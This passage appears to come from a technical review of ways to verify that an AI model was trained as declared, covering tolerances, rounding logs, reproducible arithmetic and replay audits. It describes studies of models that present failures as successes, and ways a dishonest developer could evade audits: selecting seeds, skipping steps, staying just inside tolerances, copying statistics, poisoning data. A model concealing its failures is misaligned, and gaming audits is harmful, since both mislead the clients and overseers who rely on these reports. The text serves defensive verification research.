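Any tolerance between about 2 and 100 on weight distance would have separated the two kinds of pair. The outputs separate them even better, although the ratio between the averages is smaller (20 instead of 121), because the output distances vary so little:

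| Comparison | Unchanged run | Changed run | Separation (1.645 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churn, Summers and Dinneen (all sources) | 10.5% | 10.7% | 0.3 |
| Churn, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (data order and augmentation) | 3.7% | 5.85% | 5 |
| Weight distance, Srivastava and colleagues (data order) | 1.1 | 133.2 | 15 |
| Output distance, Srivastava and colleagues (data order) | 0.26 | 5.3 | 101 |

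The first two rows use the sampling error of the test set as the spread, and the last two use the standard deviations across pairs.

The paper does not give the task or training length behind these distances, which matters a great deal because its two main experiments are very different. One trains a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 from random weights for 100 epochs (about 78,000 steps). The other fine-tunes GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, on Shakespeare for one epoch (roughly 2,100 steps).

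A short training run, or one that starts from pretrained weights, would explain the contrast with Summers and Dinneen. Changing the data order gives the two runs different gradients from the first step, while a rounding difference starts out tiny and needs time to grow. A ratio of 121 is only about seven doublings, so the rounding gap would soon catch up if it were still doubling. Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues saw this in their fine-tuned ResNet-50s, where the size of the initial disturbance hardly affected the final distance. The large ratio suggests, but does not prove, that the runs compared by Srivastava and colleagues ended before the rounding gap caught up.

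The choice of measure may also explain some of the contrast. Srivastava and colleagues did not report churn for these pairs, and an output distance of 0.26 does not determine churn, which also depends on how close each answer was to changing. They note elsewhere that models trained on different GPUs can have similar accuracy and still make very different predictions. Comparing weights may therefore have separated the two kinds of pair better than comparing labels would have.

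A tolerance on weight distance set early in training also becomes too strict as training continues. Srivastava and colleagues found that the distance between models on different GPUs kept increasing during ordinary training. In the small network that Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained 1,000 times with numerical noise, the average relative variation in the weights barely changed between the first epoch and the tenth, from 1.414 to 1.418 in their units, but its standard deviation rose from 0.05 to 0.23. If the values are normally distributed, a tolerance set after one epoch at three standard deviations above the average would reject about a quarter of the honest runs after ten.

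Passing the test does not prove that a run was honest, because some changes move the weights very little. For example, a developer could skip the last 5% of the steps. Under the smooth schedule that Summers and Dinneen used, those steps account for only about 0.02% of the summed learning rate, so skipping them might well change the weights less than switching GPUs does. Researchers have also shown that weight tolerances are unreliable in proof-of-learning, an earlier scheme in which a verifier compares its own weights with those the developer saved during training.

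### If any data order is acceptable, is any rounding?

In the method Srivastava and colleagues propose, the auditor copies some of the developer's rounding choices. A dishonest developer might therefore choose the rounding to steer training towards a model it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues answer this objection by using their comparison to argue that rounding changes a model much less than the data order does. If a client would accept a model trained with any data order, a developer who can alter only the rounding is unlikely to produce a model that the client would reject. They add that the developer must still use the agreed data and settings, so it can only select from the models that these allow and cannot plant a backdoor of its choice.

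The argument depends on rounding having a smaller effect than the seed, and the reinforcement-learning experiments of Feng and colleagues are a counterexample. The share of failures that a model admitted varied about as much between runs that differed only in rounding as between runs with different seeds, even though a new seed also changed the order of the puzzles.

In that setting, a developer who controls the rounding can influence the model about as much as one who controls the seed. This does not refute the argument as it applies to the supervised training that Srivastava and colleagues tested, where the examples are fixed. But anyone who wants to apply their comparison to a new kind of training has to measure it again.

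The other premise, that the client would accept any data order, is also doubtful. Most clients accept a random data order because they expect a typical result. They have not agreed to let the developer train many models and deliver the worst. Suppose a client needs a model that discloses at least 30% of its failures. If disclosure rates are normally distributed with the average and spread that Feng and colleagues found across seeds, a random run has about a 4% chance of falling below 30%, while the lowest of 20 runs has a more than 50% chance.

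Srivastava and colleagues are right that this kind of selection cannot produce an arbitrary backdoor, but it can produce a model that rarely reports its own failures, because ordinary training produces such models by chance. A client can limit the selection by fixing the seed, the data order and the execution configuration before training starts. The client can also state which behaviours it requires and test the delivered model for them.

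### Tests of particular behaviours

Testing a behaviour directly is the surest way to find out whether a model has it, but often a poor way to find out whether the developer trained the model as declared. For example, disclosure had a standard deviation of about 25 points across Feng and colleagues' six runs, which differed only in rounding, so the difference between two runs trained as declared would have a standard deviation of about 35. To keep false alarms at 5%, the auditor would have to tolerate differences of up to 69 points, and hardly any model would fail.

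The models really do behave differently, so more test questions would not remove the variation. The auditor also cannot predict whether training will make a model admit failure more or less often. Of 20 models trained with different seeds, ten admitted failure more often than the model they started from, and ten less often. The share of failures presented as successes ranged from 9% to 28% across these models, and from 2% to 59% across 19 runs of a larger model with 7 billion parameters.

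A behaviour that training firmly specifies makes a much better test. When Feng and colleagues taught a model an explicit rule for when to use a phrase, runs with different seeds all followed it almost perfectly. If a model followed the rule only 90% of the time, that would be strong evidence that something in its training had changed. Numerical noise alone should not cause more variation than a new seed, though nobody tested that for this rule.

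The auditor should look for behaviours that hardly vary between honest runs, while a client with safety concerns may need to look at the ones that vary a lot. A planted behaviour that honest runs never show would also stand out if the auditor tested the inputs that trigger it.

A test with thousands of questions can still leave the spread between honest runs unknown. Chang and colleagues compared how often models refuse 3,212 harmful requests. If the requests are independent, the sampling error of the correlation between two models is only about 0.005, far smaller than the gap they found between same-seed and different-seed copies. But they had only one same-seed pair from identical hardware and software, and another honest pair might have agreed much less.

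### Where to set the tolerance

A tolerance that works well against one kind of cheating can fail against another. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, showed this with a task that involves no training. A language model answered questions, and a verifier re-ran the same model on the same question to check whether a claimed answer was genuine. Honest answers vary in wording, so the verifier measured the difference in meaning between the two answers and accepted the claim if the difference was below a threshold.

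Alimoğlu chose the threshold, 0.608, on 15 questions and tested it on 15 others. It accepted 44 of 45 honest pairs of answers and rejected 104 of 105 pairs that answered different questions. That is an error rate of about 1% on an easy test, since an answer to the wrong question is easy to spot. Alimoğlu then had the model give confident but false answers to the right question. One false answer reversed the order of two Civil War battles, but its distance from a correct answer was 0.115, far below the threshold, because both texts were about the same battles.

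An alternative rule sets the threshold separately for each question. The verifier runs the model several times and calculates the distances between its own answers. It accepts the claim only if

median distance from the claim to the re-runs ≤ μ + σ

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the distances among the re-runs themselves. With five re-runs per question, the two rules gave these results:

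| Claimed answer | Rejected with fixed threshold | Rejected with threshold from re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Answer to a different question | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| False answer to the same question | 2 of 29 | 19 of 29 |
| False answer designed to pass the second rule | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The fixed threshold has to be loose enough for the question with the most variable answers, so it is far too loose for the others. Honest answers were typically only 0.088 apart. The fixed threshold caught 3 of the 29 false answers with one re-run and 2 with five. Extra re-runs make the measured distance more precise, but that doesn't help catch a false answer that really lies within the threshold. Even the best fixed threshold that rejected no honest answer, chosen after seeing all the results, caught only 9 of the 29.

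The gain comes with a risk of false alarms, because a threshold based on few re-runs is uncertain. With three re-runs instead of five, the second rule rejected 3 of the 15 honest answers. Fifteen honest answers are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

Similarly, an auditor of a training run would set the tolerance from honest repeats of that run, not from a figure published for another network. In a similar approach by Nguyen and colleagues, the verifier trains its own reference model, records statistics of the gradients and weights at every step, and checks whether those of the declared run are similar. Verification takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining once, and most of it goes into the reference run.

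One of their statistics makes it possible to calculate the smallest cheat that a given tolerance can catch. For a gradient whose entries have mean ḡ and standard deviation σ, they compute

η = ḡ² / (ḡ² + σ²)

If a dishonest developer reverses the signs of some entries, the denominator stays the same because it is the average of the squared entries. Reversing a random fraction s of the signs multiplies the mean by 1 − 2s, and therefore multiplies η by (1 − 2s)². If the verifier rejects runs whose η is less than half its reference value, it detects the reversals only when s exceeds about 15%. A stricter limit would detect smaller changes but would also reject more runs from honest developers.

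If a developer skipped the training and submitted statistics copied from a genuine run, no tolerance on these statistics would expose it. Nguyen and colleagues could not distinguish such records from those of honest runs with any of the statistical detectors they tried. Their experiments used networks of only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Their full system, which also re-runs parts of the training, rejected between 0% and 4.4% of honest runs.

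Tolerances are easier to justify for single operations than for whole training runs, because rounding errors grow little within one matrix multiplication but can be amplified over thousands of training steps. *TAO* (2025), a method for checking neural-network computations, sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation, based on mathematical bounds for rounding errors and on errors measured in practice.

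### When the verdict is pass or fail

Some audits give a yes-or-no verdict on a model, and that verdict can change even if the model doesn't. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) studied audits that check whether a model selects people from different groups at similar rates. They kept the models, the personal records and the audit code fixed, and varied only how the computer ran the models. Their results therefore concern numerical noise after training, not divergence between training runs.

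Changing only the arithmetic had little effect. Zhang and Chu had a language model with 4 billion parameters make 204,204 decisions, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic gave the same decisions as 64-bit on all three GPUs they tried. TF32, a faster format with fewer digits, changed 41 decisions on one GPU and 39 on another, but only about 22 decisions changed on both. The verdicts they had planned to test all stayed the same. In a later analysis that weighted people to represent the population, one gap between groups moved from 0.04999 to just above the limit of 0.05.

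Larger changes to the set-up had more effect. Zhang and Chu ran a 24-billion-parameter model in FP8, an 8-bit format that companies use to save memory and time, and audited its predictions of who was employed. FP8 also rounds the weights, so using it is a bigger change than rounding within the same calculation.

| | 32-bit | FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| People selected | 45% | 54% |
| Gap in selection rates between men and women | 0.0567 | 0.0417 |
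| Largest gap in true or false positive rates | 0.0515 | 0.0394 |
| Verdict at a limit of 0.05 | Fail | Pass |

When Zhang and Chu adjusted the cutoff so that both versions selected the same number of people, the FP8 version had a selection-rate gap of 0.0541 and failed that test, so the model did not clearly become fairer.

The original failure was uncertain too. The 95% interval for the 32-bit gap in selection rates ran from 0.043 to 0.070, so a different sample of people could have reversed the verdict. The same was true of every pass-or-fail verdict that changed at the cutoffs fixed in advance.

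Zhang and Chu recommend reporting two ranges. A stability interval gives the lowest and highest results across a declared list of numerical settings, and a sampling interval gives the uncertainty from testing a limited number of people. A result can be stable across every setting and still be uncertain because the sample is small.

An auditor of training runs could report the same two ranges, one for sampling error and one across honest repeats instead of numerical settings. For the churn in Summers and Dinneen's experiment, the sampling interval alone is wide enough to cover both averages. For disclosure, the sampling error is small and the range across honest repeats is very large. Zhang and Chu also want the auditor to choose the list of settings before seeing any results, because an audit based on the developer's list would certify only the settings the developer chose.

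## Checking a run step by step after removing the noise

An auditor needs no tolerance if every honest repeat of a training run matches the original bit for bit. Any difference then means the two parties did not carry out the same procedure. Several groups have built systems that both fix the seed and remove the numerical noise.

Once the noise is removed, two parties can check whether their models are identical by exchanging 32 bytes, even if the models are many gigabytes. Each party runs its model file through a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 32-byte hash. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash completely. Two models that differ by one rounding error have hashes as different as those of two unrelated models, so the method works only if all the noise has been removed.

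### Finding the first disputed step

A mismatch at the end of training does not show where the runs first diverged. To find that point, Srivastava and colleagues adapted a "verification game" that Teutsch and Reitwießner had designed for blockchains. The developer hashes the weights at regular intervals during training and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single root hash remains. Handing over the root commits the developer to all the hashed weights, because changing any of them would change the root.

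The auditor repeats the training and builds its own tree. If the roots differ, the two parties compare the hashes one level down. If the left hashes differ, the runs first diverged in the first half of training; otherwise, they diverged in the second half. Each further comparison halves the stretch to be searched. The ResNet-50 run in this study had about 78,000 steps, so with a hash every five steps, 14 comparisons would find the first disputed stretch. A judge with little computing power can then examine those five steps. The procedure also protects the developer, because an auditor has to identify where the training went wrong.

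Cryptographic proofs of correct training would make the repeat run unnecessary, but they take far more computing time. One such system takes 22 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 images. Srivastava and colleagues report that their method trains and audits a comparable step in 6 seconds.

### Rounding the noise away

If both parties calculate with more digits than they need and then round, the rounding removes most of the noise. Srivastava and colleagues train in 64-bit arithmetic and round the output of every layer to 32 bits, in both the forward and backward passes.

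Rounding alone does not remove all the noise, as one of their examples shows. They add 10.02, 13.1628132 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic and round the sum to 16 bits. Near 23, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are 0.015625 apart, and the halfway point between 23.375 and 23.390625 is 23.3828125.

| Order of addition | 32-bit sum | Rounded to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| (10.02 + 13.1628132) + 0.2 | 23.3828144 | 23.390625 |
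| (10.02 + 0.2) + 13.1628132 | 23.3828125 | 23.375 |

The second sum falls exactly on the halfway point, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down. The two sums differ by 0.0000019 before rounding and by 0.0156 afterwards, about 8,000 times as much. Rounding therefore erases nearly all the differences but magnifies the few that straddle a halfway point. One such difference is enough to change the next layer's inputs and make the runs diverge. In the experiments, models trained with rounding alone still diverged.

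The developer can fix this by logging rounding directions. Suppose the developer got the first sum and rounded up. The auditor gets the second sum and would round down, but the log contains "up", so the auditor rounds up to the next 16-bit number, 23.390625, and the two runs match again.

Copying every direction would cause new errors. If the developer's value is 23.375002 and the auditor's is 23.374998, both round to 23.375, but from opposite sides. An auditor who copied the developer's "down" would end up at 23.359375. The developer therefore writes "ignore" if its value lies within a threshold τ of the rounded number. Let ε be the spacing between neighbouring rounded numbers and d the largest difference between two GPUs on one operation. The method works if

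d < τ < ε/2 − d

If the two values straddle a halfway point, the developer's value is within d of that point and so more than τ from its rounded number, and the log records a direction. If they straddle one of the rounded numbers, the developer's value is within d, and so less than τ, of that number, and the log marks the direction as one to ignore. In every other case both parties round the same way without the log. (Srivastava and colleagues require only that d be smaller than ε and 2τ, which does not quite rule out errors in the second case.) A suitable τ exists only if d is less than a quarter of ε, which is why the parties need the extra digits.

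Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on NVIDIA A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. In both the ResNet-50 and the GPT-2 experiments, every pairing of developer and auditor ended with identical weights. The auditor corrected only about 25 of roughly 450 million values per step for ResNet-50, and 21 per step for GPT-2. Rounding more coarsely, to 27 bits or fewer, spreads the halfway points further apart. In these tests, it made corrections unnecessary without changing the accuracy.

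Compared with training without rounding and logging, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. That baseline may already have used 64-bit arithmetic, in which case the slowdown relative to ordinary training is larger.

Storage is the larger burden. The developer cannot tell which values the auditor will need to correct, so it logs an entry for every value. Each entry records one of three options, so five entries have 243 possible combinations and fit into one byte. After compression, the log takes 91 to 96 megabytes per step for the ResNet-50, about as much as the network's weights, and 18 to 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2. Over the complete runs, the logs total roughly 7 terabytes for the ResNet-50 and 40 gigabytes for GPT-2.

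### Prescribing the order of addition

The rounding log becomes unnecessary if all machines add in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a library, RepOps, that does this for the operations in common language models. Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum. RepOps lets the GPU work on many entries at once but adds the terms within each entry in a fixed sequence. This also means a dishonest developer has no log to manipulate.

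Verde itself is a procedure for settling disputes. A client gives the same job to two or more providers, and if their results differ, a referee works out which one is wrong. The referee first looks for the training step at which the providers parted. Each provider saves N checkpoints, then repeats only the disputed interval with N finer checkpoints, and so on. The repeated work adds up to

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

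of the original training, or about 5% for N = 20. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 20 checkpoints take up a few hundred gigabytes. With 100 checkpoints the repeated work falls to 1%, but the storage grows to a few terabytes.

Both providers then list the hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in the step, and the referee finds the first entry on which they disagree. If they agree on an operation's inputs but not on its output, the referee recomputes that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The result is reliable as long as one provider is honest, but if all of them cheat, the referee will accept a wrong answer.

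Arun and colleagues measured the speed of RepOps but did not report a dispute over a full training run. This first version of RepOps supported only 32-bit arithmetic on one GPU at a time.

### A pretraining run that anyone can replay

OPEN-1B applies a later version of RepOps to an entire pretraining run. Donaghy and colleagues trained the 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, which took 29.5 days on 48 H100 GPUs. They designed the run so that anyone can replay any of its 80,957 steps on a single CPU, NVIDIA GPU or Apple device and get the same bits.

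A single device then has to reproduce the work of 48 GPUs. The training text is a single numbered sequence of passages, and adding GPUs changes only which GPU reads which passage. During a replay, the device does each GPU's share in turn and adds up the gradients in the same pairs as the cluster did. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on the hardware. To take an average, a CPU normally divides by the count while an NVIDIA GPU multiplies by its reciprocal, and the last bit can differ, so both now multiply.

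Most of the large matrix products use 8-bit integers. This made the reproducible version about 1.8 times faster than its 16-bit equivalent, and it also lets the GPU add without rounding.

After every step, the cluster hashed the model, the optimizer state, the gradients and the data it had used. Hashing took about 6 seconds, and a typical step took 28 seconds. Donaghy and colleagues also published a checkpoint every 100 steps. If one H100 runs at an eighth of the speed of their eight-GPU server, it would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and almost two and a half years for the whole run. They therefore propose that many volunteers each certify a few steps. The certificates prove the origin of the final weights only if they cover every step, because a single unchecked step could hide a change.

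The run provided some evidence that replay works. It stopped and restarted several times, and Donaghy and colleagues used the hashes of the repeated steps to validate each restart. But reproducible training required more resources, so they could train OPEN-1B on only a tenth of the text used for a comparable open model, OLMo 2 1B. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks on which OLMo scored 31.9.

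### When chips round differently

Fixing the order of addition doesn't guarantee matching results on two chips that round differently within a single instruction. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how NVIDIA's matrix units compute by feeding them chosen numbers. For 16-bit inputs, the Ampere generation adds the running total and the first eight products, then adds the other eight. The newer Hopper generation adds all sixteen at once and keeps one more bit.

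Badash and colleagues used this knowledge to simulate the GPU on a CPU. Their simulator matched the real hardware on all 100,000 random matrix products. The developer would not have to change anything or accept slower training, but the simulator so far covers only matrix multiplication, not a whole training step. For finished models, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) went further and reproduced a complete forward pass of a 4-billion-parameter language model. The auditor has to know the hardware, the software versions and the batch size.

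Another solution is to make the order irrelevant. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, do this for MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which 32 numbers share one scale. After a suitable choice of unit, the numbers in a sum of products are whole numbers a and b. A 32-bit register can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) exactly. So if

Σ |aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴

then no partial sum can exceed that limit, whatever the order, and nothing gets rounded. Computing this total for every output would be slow, but the sum of all the |a| times the largest |b| is never smaller, and a quick check of that product is often enough. On ordinary web text, 99.2% of the outputs satisfied the condition. CertiSum recomputes any output that it cannot certify, using exact arithmetic.

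Rhyner and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, with one GPU and with four. The weights and optimizer states matched bit for bit. When they used the manufacturers' own routines instead, the training losses on the two brands typically differed by about 1% and at most by 20%. Each step used only 4,096 tokens, so this was a far smaller test than OPEN-1B. However, Rhyner and colleagues point out that the OPEN-1B paper reports no replay on a different number of devices, whereas they changed the number of GPUs several times during a run without changing the result.

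### Replaying a random sample

An auditor can check randomly chosen steps instead of repeating the whole run. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies this to fine-tuning by an outside provider. The provider saves regular checkpoints and seals a hashed record of every step before learning which steps the auditor will choose. The auditor then restores the checkpoint before each chosen step, replays training from there and requires an exact match with the record.

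In the main test, the provider fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters for 100 steps. It reported a false loss at step 19 and a false update size at step 35, and skipped an update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven it checked and then caught the false report at step 35. Separate, targeted checks caught the false loss at step 19 and the skipped update at step 51. In further tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 replayed steps matched exactly.

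Random checks work well against widespread cheating but poorly against a single altered step. If k of N steps are wrong and the auditor draws s of them at random, the chance of picking at least one wrong step is

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps from N. For ten draws from 200 steps, this is 41% if ten steps are wrong but only 5% if one is. To have a 90% chance of drawing a single bad step, the auditor would have to choose 180 of the 200. Replaying the steps that lead up to each chosen one improves the odds somewhat.

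Xia and colleagues tried to do better by favouring steps with unusual changes in loss or unusually large or small updates. When the cheating was a learning rate four times too high, the auditor needed 49% to 67% less time for the same chance of picking an altered step. For skipped updates, which did not stand out in the records, the auditor needed 38% more time. The researchers set the number of checks using the locations of the cheating, which a real auditor would not know.

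The systems differ widely in cost and in the hardware they support:

| System | Largest run or test | Hardware with matching results | Time relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding log, Srivastava and colleagues | ResNet-50, about 78,000 steps | Three NVIDIA GPU types | 1.2–1.4× |
| First RepOps, Arun and colleagues | Speed tests, up to 8 billion parameters | NVIDIA GPUs, one at a time | 1.7–4.7× |
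| OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion parameters, 80,957 steps | CPUs, NVIDIA and Apple GPUs | 5.2–6.8× |
| CertiSum, Rhyner and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, 200 steps | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | 1.1–1.6× |
| ReplayAudit, Xia and colleagues | 14 billion parameters, 300 steps | Same GPU type and software only | 1.1–1.5× (7 billion parameters) |

The last column is only a rough comparison because the baselines differ. OPEN-1B's figure is relative to well-optimized 16-bit training and excludes hashing. CertiSum's is relative to an inexact version of the same 4-bit program and covers only the larger inputs. Still, an auditor with the same GPUs and software as the developer can replay a run exactly with fairly little overhead. Supporting very different machines has so far added much more overhead, and CertiSum's low overhead has yet to be shown in a long run.

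### What an exact match establishes

If every step replays exactly from the declared starting point and data, the declared procedure produced these weights. This rules out skipped steps, secret changes to the weights and undeclared training examples, even the few that might be enough to plant a backdoor. If the auditor replayed only some of the steps, the conclusion applies only to those.

A mismatch is strong evidence that somebody departed from the procedure, but it does not show why. The wrong version of a library or a faulty chip would also change the hash. Tracing the mismatch to a single operation makes it much easier to tell such accidents from cheating.

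An exact match also does not show that the model behaves well, because the declared data may be biased or harmful and the replay will reproduce their effects. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit does not remove a model's biases, though it lets people examine everything that went into the model.

A match also doesn't show that another honest run would behave the same way. Feng and colleagues' models, which differed only in rounding, admitted failure at very different rates, and an exact audit would pass both the least and the most candid of them. Prescribing the rounding eliminates churn between repeats by selecting one of many possible outcomes, which may be an unusual one. Measuring how much the behaviour depends on chance still requires training several models with different seeds or different rounding.

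### Where a tolerance can still help

Many developers will not have used reproducible operations, and their auditors may not have the same GPUs. An auditor can still rerun short segments of training and check that the results match within a tolerance, starting each segment from the developer's checkpoint so that rounding differences have little time to grow.

For a single operation, the tolerance can come from a bound on the rounding error. Each addition introduces a relative error of at most u, which is about 0.00000006 in 32-bit arithmetic. To a first approximation, the error in a sum of n numbers is therefore at most

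(n − 1) × u × Σ |xᵢ|

For 4,096 numbers, this bound is about 0.02% of the sum of their absolute values, so two honest machines can differ by at most twice that. *TAO* does not carry such bounds from one operation to the next, which would be impractical for a deep model.

The tolerance for a whole training step has to be looser, because just splitting the batch differently changed an update by about 2% in the Countdown experiments. An auditor who allowed for that would still notice a skipped update or a learning rate four times too high, which change the update by 100% and 300%. But a few poisoned examples in a large batch might well change it by less than 2% and go unnoticed.

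Small deviations can also add up. Because the auditor starts each segment from the developer's checkpoint, a dishonest developer could push the weights slightly in the same direction at every step and stay within the tolerance each time. Xia and colleagues require exact matches for this reason. Comparing short segments with a tolerance is a reasonable way to find bugs, wrong settings and crude shortcuts, but it offers little protection against a developer who knows the tolerance and deliberately stays within it.
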